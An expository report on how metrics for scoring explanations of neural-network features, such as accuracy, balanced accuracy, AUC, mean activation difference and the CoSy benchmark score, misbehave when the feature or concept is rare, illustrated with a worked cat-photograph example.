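# How metrics for judging feature explanations behave when the concept is rare

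## Features, explanations and rare concepts

Interpretability research studies what the internal parts of a trained neural network compute. In much of this work, a researcher picks one part, collects the inputs to which it responds most strongly, and describes what those inputs have in common, such as dogs or legal language. This description is called an explanation. It may be wrong, so researchers score it, using any of well over a dozen formulas. Their results differ most when the concept is rare, and several of them then give a badly wrong explanation almost the same score as a correct one.

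A *feature* is any unit of a network that has a single number, its activation, for each input. The simplest case is one neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), a systematic comparison of scoring methods, also counts as features a channel of an image network, a weighted combination of neurons, and the output of a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to detect a chosen concept).

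Many of the features that researchers now explain come from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite the activity of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a *latent* and has its own activation, which is zero on most inputs. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released such autoencoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 language models. Their dictionaries have from about 16,000 to about a million latents, too many to inspect by hand.

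A language model writes a short description of a feature from the texts on which the feature is most active, and public directories such as Neuronpedia publish the results (Karne 2026, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*). Researchers then test the description with a method that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang 2026) describes and that goes back to work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. A judge, also a language model, receives the description and fresh inputs and predicts how the feature behaves on them. Researchers compare these predictions with the recorded activations.

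This demanding reading treats the explanation as a prediction that the feature fires on inputs that contain the concept and on no others. Karne's experiment shows how a plausible label can fail as such a prediction. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian (in both Latin and Cyrillic script) and selected features whose labels described content. If the labels were right, those features should have fired on the same content in any language. Their rate of failing to fire was up to four times as high on the Serbian versions as on a rewording in English. Karne regards this gap as an upper bound, because the selected features had already fired on the English and Russian versions. Still, a reader could not have foreseen the gap from the wording of the labels.

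All of this concerns the inputs that make a feature fire. Explanations of how a feature affects the network's output are a separate kind, which Oikarinen and colleagues do not consider.

### Two lists

An explanation's score is some measure of how well two lists agree. Both lists cover the same inputs in the same order. For each input, the first list gives the feature's activation when the network runs on it, and the second shows whether the concept is present.

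Oikarinen and colleagues fitted 19 published evaluation methods into this form, including some that look quite different from each other. In one, crowd workers say whether a feature's top images show a dog, which compares only a small part of the lists. Another correlates the feature's real activations with those a language model guesses from the explanation.

The methods differ in where the concept labels come from. Some researchers use a dataset that people have already annotated. Others pay raters, use a model to predict the labels, or generate inputs from a prompt and count every one as an example of the concept. The methods also differ in what they count as one input: a whole image, a single pixel, a passage of text, or a token (a word or piece of a word). This choice affects how rare a feature appears to be. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, scattered at random, fires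 at least once in about 9.5% of hundred-token passages.

Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy example with six pictures, in order a dog, a cat, a dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a feature that fires only on pets. The feature's activation list is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the list for the explanation "dog" is 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The lists differ only at the cat.

### Cutting activations into "fires" and "silent"

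Real activations are rarely just zeros and ones, but many scores require yes-or-no values. Converting activations into these values is called *binarisation*.

A sparse autoencoder latent is usually counted as firing when its activation is above 0. Karne uses this cutoff, and so does *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on artificial data. The cutoff is less arbitrary than it sounds. The autoencoders of McDougall and colleagues learn a separate threshold for each latent during training and set every value below it to exactly zero, so any active latent has already reached its learned threshold.

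Many other features have no such gap between silence and activity. For these, Oikarinen and colleagues count the top fraction α of activations as firing. With α = 0.05, the highest 5% count as firing and the rest as silent. They usually pick α separately for each metric by trying several values on a small set of held-out features. For hidden neurons whose true function nobody knows, they fix α at 0.005. Under this rule, the feature fires on a fraction α of inputs by construction, so the evaluator sets how rare the feature is by choosing α.

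The concept list may also need a threshold, because its entries can be the fraction of raters who saw the concept in a picture or a model's probability that the concept is there. The normal practice is to round at 0.5.

Binarisation loses information because an input that barely clears the threshold counts the same as one with ten times the activation. Some metrics can use the raw activations instead, such as correlation and the mean activation difference (the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it).

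### Four cells and two rates

Once both lists hold only zeros and ones, every input falls into one of four cells.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| **Feature silent** | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Here the feature's firing is the truth and the explanation is the prediction, so a false positive is an input where the explanation predicts firing but the feature does not fire. The Serbian sentences on which Karne's features do not fire are false positives in this sense.

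Write n for the number of inputs. Two rates describe the margins of the table:

- the firing rate, π = (TP + FN) / n, is the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active;
- the concept rate, q = (TP + FP) / n, is the fraction of inputs that contain the concept.

Subtracting π from q gives q − π = (FP − FN) / n. There must therefore be false positives if the concept is much more common than the feature's firing, and false negatives if it is much less common. Equal rates don't rule out errors, because false positives and false negatives cancel when there are equal numbers of each.

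Precision and recall also come from the cells. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of inputs that contain the concept among those on which the feature fires. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of inputs on which the feature fires among those that contain the concept.

An explanation that produces false negatives is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of "black cat" for a feature that fires on all cats. An explanation is also too narrow if it names only one of several unrelated concepts that the feature responds to. An explanation that produces false positives is too broad, like "animals" for a feature that fires only on dogs, or "bird" for one that fires only on birds in flight. The standard labelling method makes this second error more likely. If the language model that writes the description is shown only inputs that strongly activate the feature, it gets no examples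 of sitting birds, which would show that "bird" is too broad.

### Which list is the truth

The mathematics does not require treating the firing as the truth. Someone who wants to detect dogs with a feature will naturally treat the content of the picture as the truth and the firing as the prediction. Oikarinen and colleagues call predicting the firing from the concept *simulation* and predicting the concept from the firing *classification*, and they describe their preference for simulation as arbitrary.

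The trouble is that precision and recall trade names. In the toy case above, with the pet feature and the explanation "dog":

| Quantity | Value | Name if firing is the truth | Name if the concept is the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the 3 pictures on which the feature fires, the share that show a dog | 2/3 | recall | precision |
| Of the 2 pictures that show a dog, the share on which the feature fires | 2/2 | precision | recall |

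The two conventions use the same counts but swap the names "precision" and "recall", and published work uses both. Zhou and colleagues, in a 2015 paper on networks that recognise scenes, had people judge the top images for each neuron and reported the result as precision, which is recall under the simulation convention. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat each latent as a classifier for a known artificial feature, so their precision is also recall under the simulation convention. Precision figures from the two groups of papers therefore measure different quantities.

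Balanced accuracy, AUC (the area under the ROC curve) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) also change with the convention, and Oikarinen and colleagues report a second, "inverse" version of each. Accuracy, F1 and intersection over union (IoU) don't change, because swapping false positives and false negatives leaves their formulas the same. From here on, this report treats firing as the truth and converts results from papers that use the opposite convention.

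### How rare concepts are

In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, each class makes up 0.1% of the images. The CUB collection of bird photographs is annotated for attributes such as wing colour. Researchers dropped the rarer attributes, so the 112 they use in concept bottleneck models (networks that must pass their decision through a layer of named concepts) each appear in at least 5% of the images.

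Oikarinen and colleagues similarly limited their language-model experiments, which used 204,800 tokens of web text, to features that predict the 500 most common tokens. They did this partly to save computation and partly to have enough positive examples. Such limits are sensible, but they tend to exclude the rarest concepts from the experiments that could show how a metric handles them.

Firing rates are far lower in sparse autoencoders. The mean firing rate is L0, the average number of latents active on one input, divided by the total number of latents. In the Gemma Scope 2 release, an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 150 has a mean firing rate of 0.9%, and one with a million latents and an L0 of 10 has a rate of 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

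Those figures are means, and latents within a single dictionary vary widely around them. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three types of autoencoder, each with 32 latents active per token, and reports median firing rates of 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10%. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a set of autoencoders for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, describes it as satisfactory if about 10% of latents do not fire once in 100,000 tokens. It also aims to keep the share of latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens below 2%. Firing rates were generally lower in wider dictionaries, as one would expect when the number of active latents stays fixed and the total number grows.

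In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, which many had suspected were training artifacts. When they removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, far fewer frequent latents appeared, so the frequent latents seem to reflect real features of the model. In one autoencoder, they found a latent for words beginning with "R" that fires on 16% of tokens and one for words beginning with "Br" that fires on 0.6%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave their artificial data a similar spread, with base firing rates from 0.05% to 40%.

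An evaluator who scores a whole dictionary therefore applies one formula to features whose rates differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands, usually without knowing in advance which features are rare.

### A running example

Suppose a network processes 1,000,000 photographs, and one of its features fires on 1,000 of them, all pictures of cats. The firing rate π is 0.1%, the same as the rate of an ImageNet class. Half of the cats are black. The collection also contains 1,000 pictures of rabbits and 1,000 of teapots, none of which include a cat. Here are five candidate explanations and the cells that each produces.

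| Explanation | Illustration | TP | FP | FN | TN | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "cat" | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Too narrow | "black cat" | 500 | 0 | 500 | 999,000 | 0.05% |
| Too broad | "cat or rabbit" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 998,000 | 0.2% |
| Unrelated | "teapot" | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 998,000 | 0.1% |
| Empty | "cat playing a violin" | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0% |

The unrelated explanation has the same concept rate as the exact one, so matching the rates would not reveal that it is wrong. An empty explanation arises easily. A description so specific that no test input fits it is empty on that test set, and a judge that always answers "does not fire" produces the same row.

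Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would contain no firings about nine times in ten, and on such a sample, predicting "does not fire" for every token would always be correct.

With a million inputs, an explanation can get at least 1,000 firings wrong. The table shows that true positives fall from 1,000 for the exact explanation to zero for the unrelated one, while true negatives fall from 999,000 to 998,000.

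## Accuracy and mean absolute deviation

Accuracy is the fraction of inputs on which the explanation correctly predicts whether the feature fires. Correct predictions fall into two of the four cells, so

accuracy = (TP + TN) / n.

For the cat feature, which fires on 1,000 of a million photographs, the five explanations score as follows.

| Explanation | Illustration | Errors (FP + FN) | Accuracy |
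|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "cat" | 0 | 1 |
| Too narrow | "black cat" | 500 | 0.9995 |
| Too broad | "cat or rabbit" | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Empty | "cat playing a violin" | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Unrelated | "teapot" | 2,000 | 0.998 |

All five scores round to 1.00 because nearly all inputs are true negatives. "Teapot" has no true positives, but its 998,000 true negatives give it a score of 0.998. More generally, accuracy never falls below 1 − π − q, because false negatives cannot outnumber the firings and false positives cannot outnumber the inputs that contain the concept. When the firing rate and the concept's rate are both 0.1%, every explanation scores at least 0.998.

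### Predicting nothing

An empty explanation is wrong exactly when the feature fires, so its accuracy is 1 − π. Here that is 0.999, the same as for "cat or rabbit", even though "cat or rabbit" matches every firing and the empty explanation matches none.

The accuracy of any explanation is 1 − π, the accuracy of the empty explanation, plus (TP − FP) / n. An explanation is therefore more accurate than the empty one only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means a precision above one half. "Cat or rabbit" has a precision of exactly one half, so it ties with the empty explanation. "Cat, rabbit or teapot" also finds every cat, but its 2,000 false positives lower its accuracy to 0.998, which is below the empty explanation's and the same as that of "teapot" alone.

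Machine learning researchers have long known this problem as the accuracy paradox. Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020), in *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, give the standard example of a classifier that is 95% accurate because it always predicts the class that 95% of instances belong to. They also found that knowing about the problem had not changed practice much. In data up to mid-2020, accuracy was reported for 38% of 2,298 benchmark datasets, and for 83% of those it was the only kind of metric reported.

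In one medical example, the accuracy ranking reverses when the condition becomes rare. In *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to recognise malignant lung nodules from details such as the patient's age and the nodule's diameter. On their 679 nodules, about half of them malignant, the network was right about 75% of the time, and always answering "benign" was right about 50% of the time. If only one nodule in 100 were malignant, always answering "benign" would be 99% accurate, while the network's accuracy would stay near 75% because it would still misclassify one benign nodule in four.

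The baseline also differs between features, which matters when scoring a whole dictionary of sparse autoencoder latents. An empty explanation scores 0.99999 for a latent that fires on one token in 100,000, while a good explanation of a latent that fires on 20% of tokens scores 0.97 if it is right on 97% of all tokens. A high average accuracy over a dictionary may therefore show little more than that most latents rarely fire.

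### How the penalty shrinks with the firing rate

We can calculate how much errors lower accuracy for any firing rate, not just the one in the running example. If a feature matches its concept perfectly, π = q and accuracy is 1. Removing a fraction p of the concept labels at random turns pπn true positives into false negatives, and accuracy falls to 1 − pπ. Adding pπn labels to inputs without the concept instead creates the same number of false positives and lowers accuracy by the same amount.

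Oikarinen and colleagues remove half of the positive labels (p = 1/2) to imitate an explanation that is too narrow, and double their number (p = 1) to imitate one that is too broad. The first change lowers accuracy by π/2 and the second by π, where π is the fraction of inputs that contain the concept.

| Firing rate π | Cost of halving the labels | Cost of doubling the labels | Accuracy of an empty explanation |
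|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.01% | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

Their simulations, with 500,000 inputs in each run, agree with these formulas. An error counts as detected only if it lowers the score by more than 0.001. Accuracy detects both errors at firing rates of 50%, 10% and 1%. At 0.1% it never detects the halved labels and detects the doubled ones in about half of the runs, because the expected fall from doubling is then right at the threshold. At 0.01% it detects neither. The threshold is arbitrary, but a smaller one would only lower the firing rate at which accuracy starts to fail, because the falls from both errors shrink to zero with π.

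Real explanations are seldom perfect, and removing labels at random from a poor one can even raise its accuracy. This happens when the labels include more false positives than true positives. Deleting half of the labels for "cat, rabbit or teapot" turns about 500 true positives into errors but removes about 1,000 false positives, so accuracy rises from 0.998 to 0.9985. Deleting the remaining labels raises it to 0.999.

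Accuracy is still useful because it shows how often an explanation's predictions are wrong. An accuracy of 0.999 means one wrong prediction per thousand inputs. For someone who wants to predict a feature on ordinary data and considers all errors equally bad, the most accurate explanation is the best one. That person might reasonably accept an empty explanation, but an interpretability researcher usually wouldn't, because the explanation was supposed to explain the firings.

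Accuracy works tolerably well when concepts are common. At a firing rate of 10%, an explanation that misses half of the firings loses five percentage points of accuracy, which is hard to overlook. At 1%, it loses only half a point, and readers can't interpret the score unless they know that never predicting a firing would score 0.99.

One repair is to build the baseline into the score, as Cohen's kappa does. It computes the agreement E that two unrelated lists with the same rates would show by chance, E = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q), and rescales accuracy to (accuracy − E) / (1 − E). Kappa uses the same four cells as accuracy, but it shows differences that the true negatives hide in accuracy. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, chose kappa as their main metric for recognising pain in the faces of sheep. A constant answer of "no pain" is 69% accurate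 on their images and has a kappa of 0. In the cat example, kappa is 1 for the exact explanation, about 0.67 for both "black cat" and "cat or rabbit", and nearly 0 for the empty and unrelated ones.

### Two meanings of mean absolute deviation

Mean absolute deviation can be the average gap between the predicted and the actual activation, a quantity better known as mean absolute error. With aᵢ for the activation on input i and cᵢ for the value that the explanation predicts, it is

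(1/n) Σ |aᵢ − cᵢ|.

If both lists hold only zeros and ones, each wrong prediction adds 1 to the sum and each correct one adds nothing. The mean absolute deviation is then (FP + FN) / n, which is one minus accuracy. It therefore has all the weaknesses of accuracy, but lower scores are better.

Using graded activations does not help much. An empty explanation predicts 0 everywhere, so its error is the feature's mean activation (assuming, as with sparse autoencoder latents, that activations are never negative). If the cat feature has an average activation of 4 on its 1,000 photographs, the mean over the whole collection is 0.004. That error looks excellent next to activations of around 4, but it is low only because the feature rarely fires.

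The best constant prediction for a feature that rarely fires is 0, because the median minimises mean absolute error and is 0 for any feature that is inactive on more than half of the inputs. A judge who considers each input separately can also do best by predicting 0. If the judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a binary feature fires, predicting a value x has an expected error of 0.3(1 − x) + 0.7x = 0.3 + 0.4x. This is smallest at x = 0, so the judge minimises expected error by predicting 0 instead of 0.3.

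With squared error, the best prediction would be 0.3. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by stating honest probabilities. Blagec and colleagues give the Brier score, the mean squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, as an example of such a rule, and they report the criticism that accuracy is not proper even on balanced data. Switching to the Brier score would lead judges to give more honest probabilities, but it would not solve the problem with rare concepts, since an empty explanation of a binary feature still has an error of only π.

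Dividing the mean absolute error by the mean activation removes the effect of the firing rate. For the binary cat feature, the exact explanation then has an error of 0, "black cat" 0.5, "cat or rabbit" 1, the empty explanation 1 and "teapot" 2. These gaps are wide enough to see, but "cat or rabbit", which finds every firing, still ties with the empty explanation, which finds none.

In its other sense, mean absolute deviation is the average distance of a list of values from their own mean. A binary feature that is 1 on a fraction π of inputs has mean π. Its distance from the mean is 1 − π on those inputs and π on the rest, so its mean absolute deviation is 2π(1 − π). For the cat feature, this is 0.001998. The calculation doesn't use concept labels, so the value is the same whether the explanation is "cat" or "teapot". It measures how much the feature varies and cannot score an explanation.

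In interpretability papers, "MAD" usually stands for neither of these. Oikarinen and colleagues use it for the mean activation difference, which compares inputs with and without the concept, and they list three studies from 2023 and 2024 that score explanations with it or a close variant. The confusion is serious because the two scales run in opposite directions. For a binary feature, a mean activation difference of 0.9 indicates a close match, whereas a mean absolute error of 0.9 means nine predictions in ten are wrong.

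### Concept accuracy in bottleneck models

Accuracy remains common in work on concept bottleneck models. Developers train each unit in the bottleneck layer to fire for one concept, so the explanation is chosen before training and the score measures how well the unit matches it. The trivial baseline is a unit that never fires. This is equivalent to always predicting "absent", so its accuracy is 1 − q.

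*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports accuracy for binary concepts and mean absolute error for continuous ones. *Clarity* (2026) instead measures how many of the concepts active on an input are correct, and assigns 0 when none is active, so a model gains nothing by activating no concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) gives separate figures for each concept, along with the number of positive examples. Accuracy is informative for one of its concepts, urgency, because the concept is common, occurring in 553 of 1,000 test emails. The accuracy calculated from the published figures is about 90%, compared with 45% for always answering "absent" and 55% for always answering "present".

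In the CUB bird photographs, a unit that never fires is 95% accurate for a concept present in 5% of images, the minimum frequency in that collection. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured an average concept accuracy of 94.8% for a standard bottleneck model when all images of a species share the same labels. This similarity doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing, because a unit that never fires is less accurate for more common concepts, and the model's AUC was 89%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

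Their results with separate labels for each image are more troubling. The standard model had a concept accuracy of 80.2% but an AUC of only 64.0%. A variant restricted to small patches of the image had a lower accuracy (74.8%) but a higher AUC (70.2%). Anyone choosing between the two by concept accuracy would pick the model that is worse at ranking images with a concept above images without it.

Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán compare their bottleneck model's concept accuracy with that of a constant answer. The model assigns each region of a sheep's face to one of several states, such as "ear flat" or "ear rotated". It was right on 80.1% of 1,941 regions, while always naming the most common state for that part of the face would have been right on 86.9%. Yet the model had clearly learned something, since it identified 52.5% of the rotated ears, which make up 9.1% of all ears, and 58.7% of the partly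 closed eyes, which make up 14.2% of all eyes. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the model loses a little accuracy on the dominant states in exchange for detecting the rare ones that indicate pain, and they recommend reporting the share identified for each concept beside its base rate.

The recommendation is sound, but their own counts don't support the idea of a trade. Splitting the pooled figure by part of the face gives:

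| Part of the face | Regions | Model's accuracy | Always naming the commonest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 876 | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Eyes | 733 | 92.0% | 85.8% |
| Nose | 332 | 25.6% | 89.2% |

Eyes have only two states, so always answering "open" is the same as always answering "absent" for "partly closed". The model beats that baseline by six points, and it also beats the baseline for ears. The entire shortfall comes from the nose, where the model misses three-quarters of the examples of the most common state.

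## Balanced accuracy, AUC and mean activation difference

True negatives dominate accuracy because accuracy is a single average over all inputs. One fix is to split the inputs into two groups and weight each group's average equally. Balanced accuracy, AUC and the mean activation difference are versions of this idea.

This correction only partly works for rare concepts, because one group is tiny and the other is huge. A few hundred errors can greatly change the average for a group of 1,000 but have no visible effect on the average for a group of 999,000. How the evaluator splits the inputs determines which errors have almost no effect on the score. If the split is by whether the feature fires, false positives fall in the huge group where it doesn't, so an explanation can be far too broad and still score well. If the split is by whether the concept is present, false negatives fall in the huge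 group without the concept, so an explanation can also score well when it is far too narrow.

### Splitting by firing

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of silent inputs that lack the concept.

balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

For the cat feature, "black cat" has a recall of 0.5 and no false positives, so its balanced accuracy is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. "Cat or rabbit" has perfect recall and 1,000 false positives among 999,000 silent photographs, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.999) / 2 = 0.9995. "Black cat" loses 0.25 for missing half of the firings, while "cat or rabbit" loses only 0.0005 even though half of its positive predictions are false.

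The general formula is easy to derive. Start from an exact explanation of a feature with firing rate π, and double its labels by adding πn of them to silent inputs. There are (1 − π)n silent inputs, so the share that the explanation gets wrong rises from zero to π/(1 − π). Balanced accuracy gives this group half the weight, so the score falls by

π / (2(1 − π)).

Doubling the number of positive labels lowers balanced accuracy by 0.056 at a firing rate of 10%, by 0.005 at 1% and by 0.0005 at 0.1%. Halving the number lowers it by 0.25 at every firing rate, because recall drops to one half.

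Doubling the number of positive labels lowers plain accuracy by π, which for rare features is about twice the drop in balanced accuracy. Switching to balanced accuracy because concepts are rare therefore makes broad explanations harder to catch. The switch does correct the score of the empty explanation, which falls from 0.999 to 0.5.

Balanced accuracy can be as high for a very broad label as for a precise one. Suppose a vague label fits every cat and also half of the photographs that don't activate the feature, 499,500 of them. Only about one in 500 of its predictions is correct, but its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, the same as that of "black cat", whose predictions are all correct.

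AUC is the chance that the explanation gives a randomly drawn firing input a higher concept score than a randomly drawn silent input, with half credit for a tie. When the concept labels are only zeros and ones, AUC equals balanced accuracy. Both are (1 + r − f)/2, where r is recall and f is the share of silent inputs that contain the concept.

- The firing input ranks higher if it contains the concept and the silent one does not, which has probability r(1 − f).
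- The two tie if both contain the concept or neither does, which has probability rf + (1 − r)(1 − f).
- Adding half of the tie probability to the probability of a win gives (1 + r − f) / 2.

Balanced accuracy is the average of r and 1 − f, which is also (1 + r − f) / 2.

With graded labels, such as a model's probability that a picture shows a cat, AUC can reward finer distinctions, but the dilution remains. Suppose a labelling model gives all 1,000 rabbits a slightly higher score than any of the 1,000 cats, and gives everything else a lower one. Each cat still outranks 998,000 of the 999,000 photographs on which the feature is silent, so AUC is 0.999. Yet the 1,000 pictures with the highest concept scores are all rabbits, and the feature fires on none of them. AUPRC, which the next section covers, would reveal this failure.

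### Splitting by concept

Swapping the roles of the two lists changes which errors a metric misses. Oikarinen and colleagues define inverse balanced accuracy as the average of precision and the share of inputs without the concept on which the feature is inactive. Inverse AUC is the chance that a random input with the concept has a higher activation than a random input without it. The mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs with the concept minus the average on inputs without it.

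For a feature whose activation is 0 or 1, the first average is precision and the second is FN / (FN + TN). The difference is then exactly twice the inverse balanced accuracy minus one, so the two scores must rank explanations in the same order. The cat example gives:

| Explanation | Illustration | Balanced accuracy and AUC | Inverse balanced accuracy | Mean activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
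| Exact | "cat" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Too narrow | "black cat" | 0.75 | 0.99975 | 0.9995 |
| Too broad | "cat or rabbit" | 0.9995 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Empty | "cat playing a violin" | 0.5 | undefined | undefined |
| Unrelated | "teapot" | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | −0.001 |

"Black cat" now scores almost perfectly. The 500 cats of other colours count as inputs without the concept, along with 999,000 photographs that have zero activation, so they raise that group's average activation only from 0 to 0.0005. In general, halving the labels of an exact explanation leaves πn/2 firings among the (1 − π/2)n inputs without the concept. This lowers the mean activation difference by π/(2 − π) and the inverse balanced accuracy by half of that. Doubling the labels lowers them by 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, whatever the firing rate.

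With graded activations, the mean activation difference can even be higher for the narrow explanation than for the broad one. Suppose that black cats activate the feature at 5 and other cats at 3. "Cat" scores 4, the average over all cats, while "black cat" scores 4.998 even though it misses half of the cases in which the feature fires. Someone looking for the feature's strongest trigger might want the answer "black cat", but "cat" better describes when the feature fires.

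Inverse AUC rewards strong activations less directly, but it is just as insensitive to the cats that the explanation leaves out. Even if every other cat activated the feature more than every black cat did, each black cat would still outrank 999,000 of the 999,500 photographs without a black cat, for a score of 0.9995.

These scores catch an overly broad explanation only if the test set contains inputs that fit the explanation but do not activate the feature. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a sparse autoencoder latent described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected the phrase in English text with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, its AUC was 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. (Their AUC treats the concept as the truth, so it is the inverse AUC here.) The description was too broad, but testing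 only on English text could not have revealed this.

### Generated images and missing labels

A practical advantage of splitting by concept is that an evaluator can create inputs that contain the concept. If the explanation is "snorkelling" and no labelled dataset has that category, the evaluator can generate fifty pictures of it with an image generator.

In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) turned this into a benchmark for vision models. They prompted a text-to-image model with the explanation, usually in the form "realistic photo of a close up of" the concept, to generate 50 images. They then ran the network on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs, typically the validation set of the network's training dataset. They compared the feature's activations on the two sets using inverse AUC and a version of the mean activation difference.

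As a check, they scored output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers, where the correct label is the name of the class. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random ones. The mean activation difference averaged between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct labels and stayed within 0.2 of zero for random ones. The benchmark therefore separates correct labels from unrelated ones very well. The check did not include partly correct labels, which are the ones where the choice of metric matters.

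The published AUC formula gives no credit for ties, which matters for rare features. This makes little difference for neurons that take a different value on every image, but a sparse autoencoder latent is exactly zero on most inputs. For an unrelated explanation of such a latent, almost every comparison is a tie, so the explanation would score about 0 instead of the 0.5 that Kopf and colleagues describe as random. The explanation "cat or rabbit" would score about 0.5 instead of 0.75.

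The other detail has larger consequences. A raw mean activation difference depends on the units of the activations, so Kopf and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation of the activations on the control set. Take a feature that is either silent or active at a fixed level h, and that fires on a fraction π of the control images. If the explanation is exact, the average on the generated images is h and the average on the control set is πh. The control set's standard deviation is h√(π(1 − π)). The h cancels, and the score is

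(1 − π) / √(π(1 − π)) = √((1 − π)/π),

which is about 1/√π when π is small. A perfect explanation thus has no fixed score. The rarer the feature, the higher the score.

| Firing rate π | Score if the feature fires on every generated image | Score if it fires on half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 31.6 | 15.8 |
| 0.01% | 100.0 | 50.0 |

"Cat or rabbit" scores 15.8, five times as high as an exact explanation of a feature that fires on a tenth of images. An explanation of the cat feature that worked for only one generated image in ten would score 3.1, which is still higher. The score can rank explanations of one feature, because they share the same denominator, but it makes no sense to use it to compare features of different rarity. Dividing instead by the feature's average activation when it fires would also remove the units, and it would keep the score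 of an exact explanation close to 1 at any low firing rate.

For the rarest features, the standard deviation in the denominator depends largely on chance. If a feature fires on one input in 100,000, a control set of 50,000 inputs has about a 61% chance of containing no firings. The standard deviation is then zero and the score is undefined. An exact explanation scores 224 if the feature fires once in the control set and 158 if it fires twice.

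In tests by Kopf and colleagues, correct labels scored well below 32, even though each class made up only 0.1% of the images, because the neurons were not all-or-nothing. Correct labels averaged 6.5 on one network and 13.1 on another, with the same class frequency and practically the same AUC. The size of the score therefore depends on the shape of the activation distribution as well as on the quality of the label.

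Oikarinen and colleagues point out that generated data also has a labelling problem. The evaluator labels the generated images as containing the concept and every control image as lacking it, but a large control set will usually contain some real examples. If someone adds 50 generated cats to the running example and uses its million photographs as the control set, the 1,000 photographs of real cats are wrongly labelled "no cat".

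When most cats are unlabelled, a metric sensitive to missing labels would give the correct explanation a low score. For a feature that responds to cats and nothing else, recall would be 50 out of 1,050, or about 5%. Inverse balanced accuracy is 0.9995, because the 1,000 unlabelled cats are only about a thousandth of the million photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore regard insensitivity to missing labels as desirable with this kind of data. Kopf and colleagues tested the effect by removing the true class from the control set, and their results barely changed. Their AUC scores could change by only about 0.001, because the class was a thousandth of the control set.

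The property that makes this method convenient is also its weakness. If the explanation is "black cat", the generator makes 50 black cats, the feature fires on all of them, and the control set is the same million photographs, so every number in the calculation is the same as for "cat". The evaluator cannot tell a cat that nobody labelled from a cat that the explanation fails to cover, so no formula applied to these numbers can separate the two explanations.

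Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two ways to get the additional information needed. An evaluator can measure precision on generated inputs and recall on real data, as Huang and colleagues did for language models in 2023. Alternatively, a second model can supply the missing labels by labeling every input for the concept, including the control images.

### Searching for the label with the best score

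A biased metric does more damage when a method searches for explanations that score well on it. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search. A language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the feature's average activation on those pictures. The language model receives the scores and proposes a new concept, repeating this for ten rounds. Finally, it suggests one broader concept that summarises the best three, and the method returns the highest-scoring concept.

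Zaigrajew and colleagues preferred average activation on generated images as their search target because AUC and the mean activation difference need a control set, and AUC often saturates, with many good candidates scoring close to 1. However, the control set's mean and standard deviation are constant for any one feature, so ranking concepts by average activation gives the same order as ranking them by CoSy's mean activation difference. The search therefore optimizes one of the two scores that the paper uses as its main benchmark.

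That score does not reward covering more of the firings. If pictures of a broad concept are a mixture of pictures of its parts, their average activation cannot exceed that of the part with the highest average. The summary step is therefore unlikely to raise the score. For one neuron, the search settled on "weightlifting" and the summary step offered "table-based exercise", which scored lower even though Zaigrajew and colleagues thought it captured the neuron's broader meaning.

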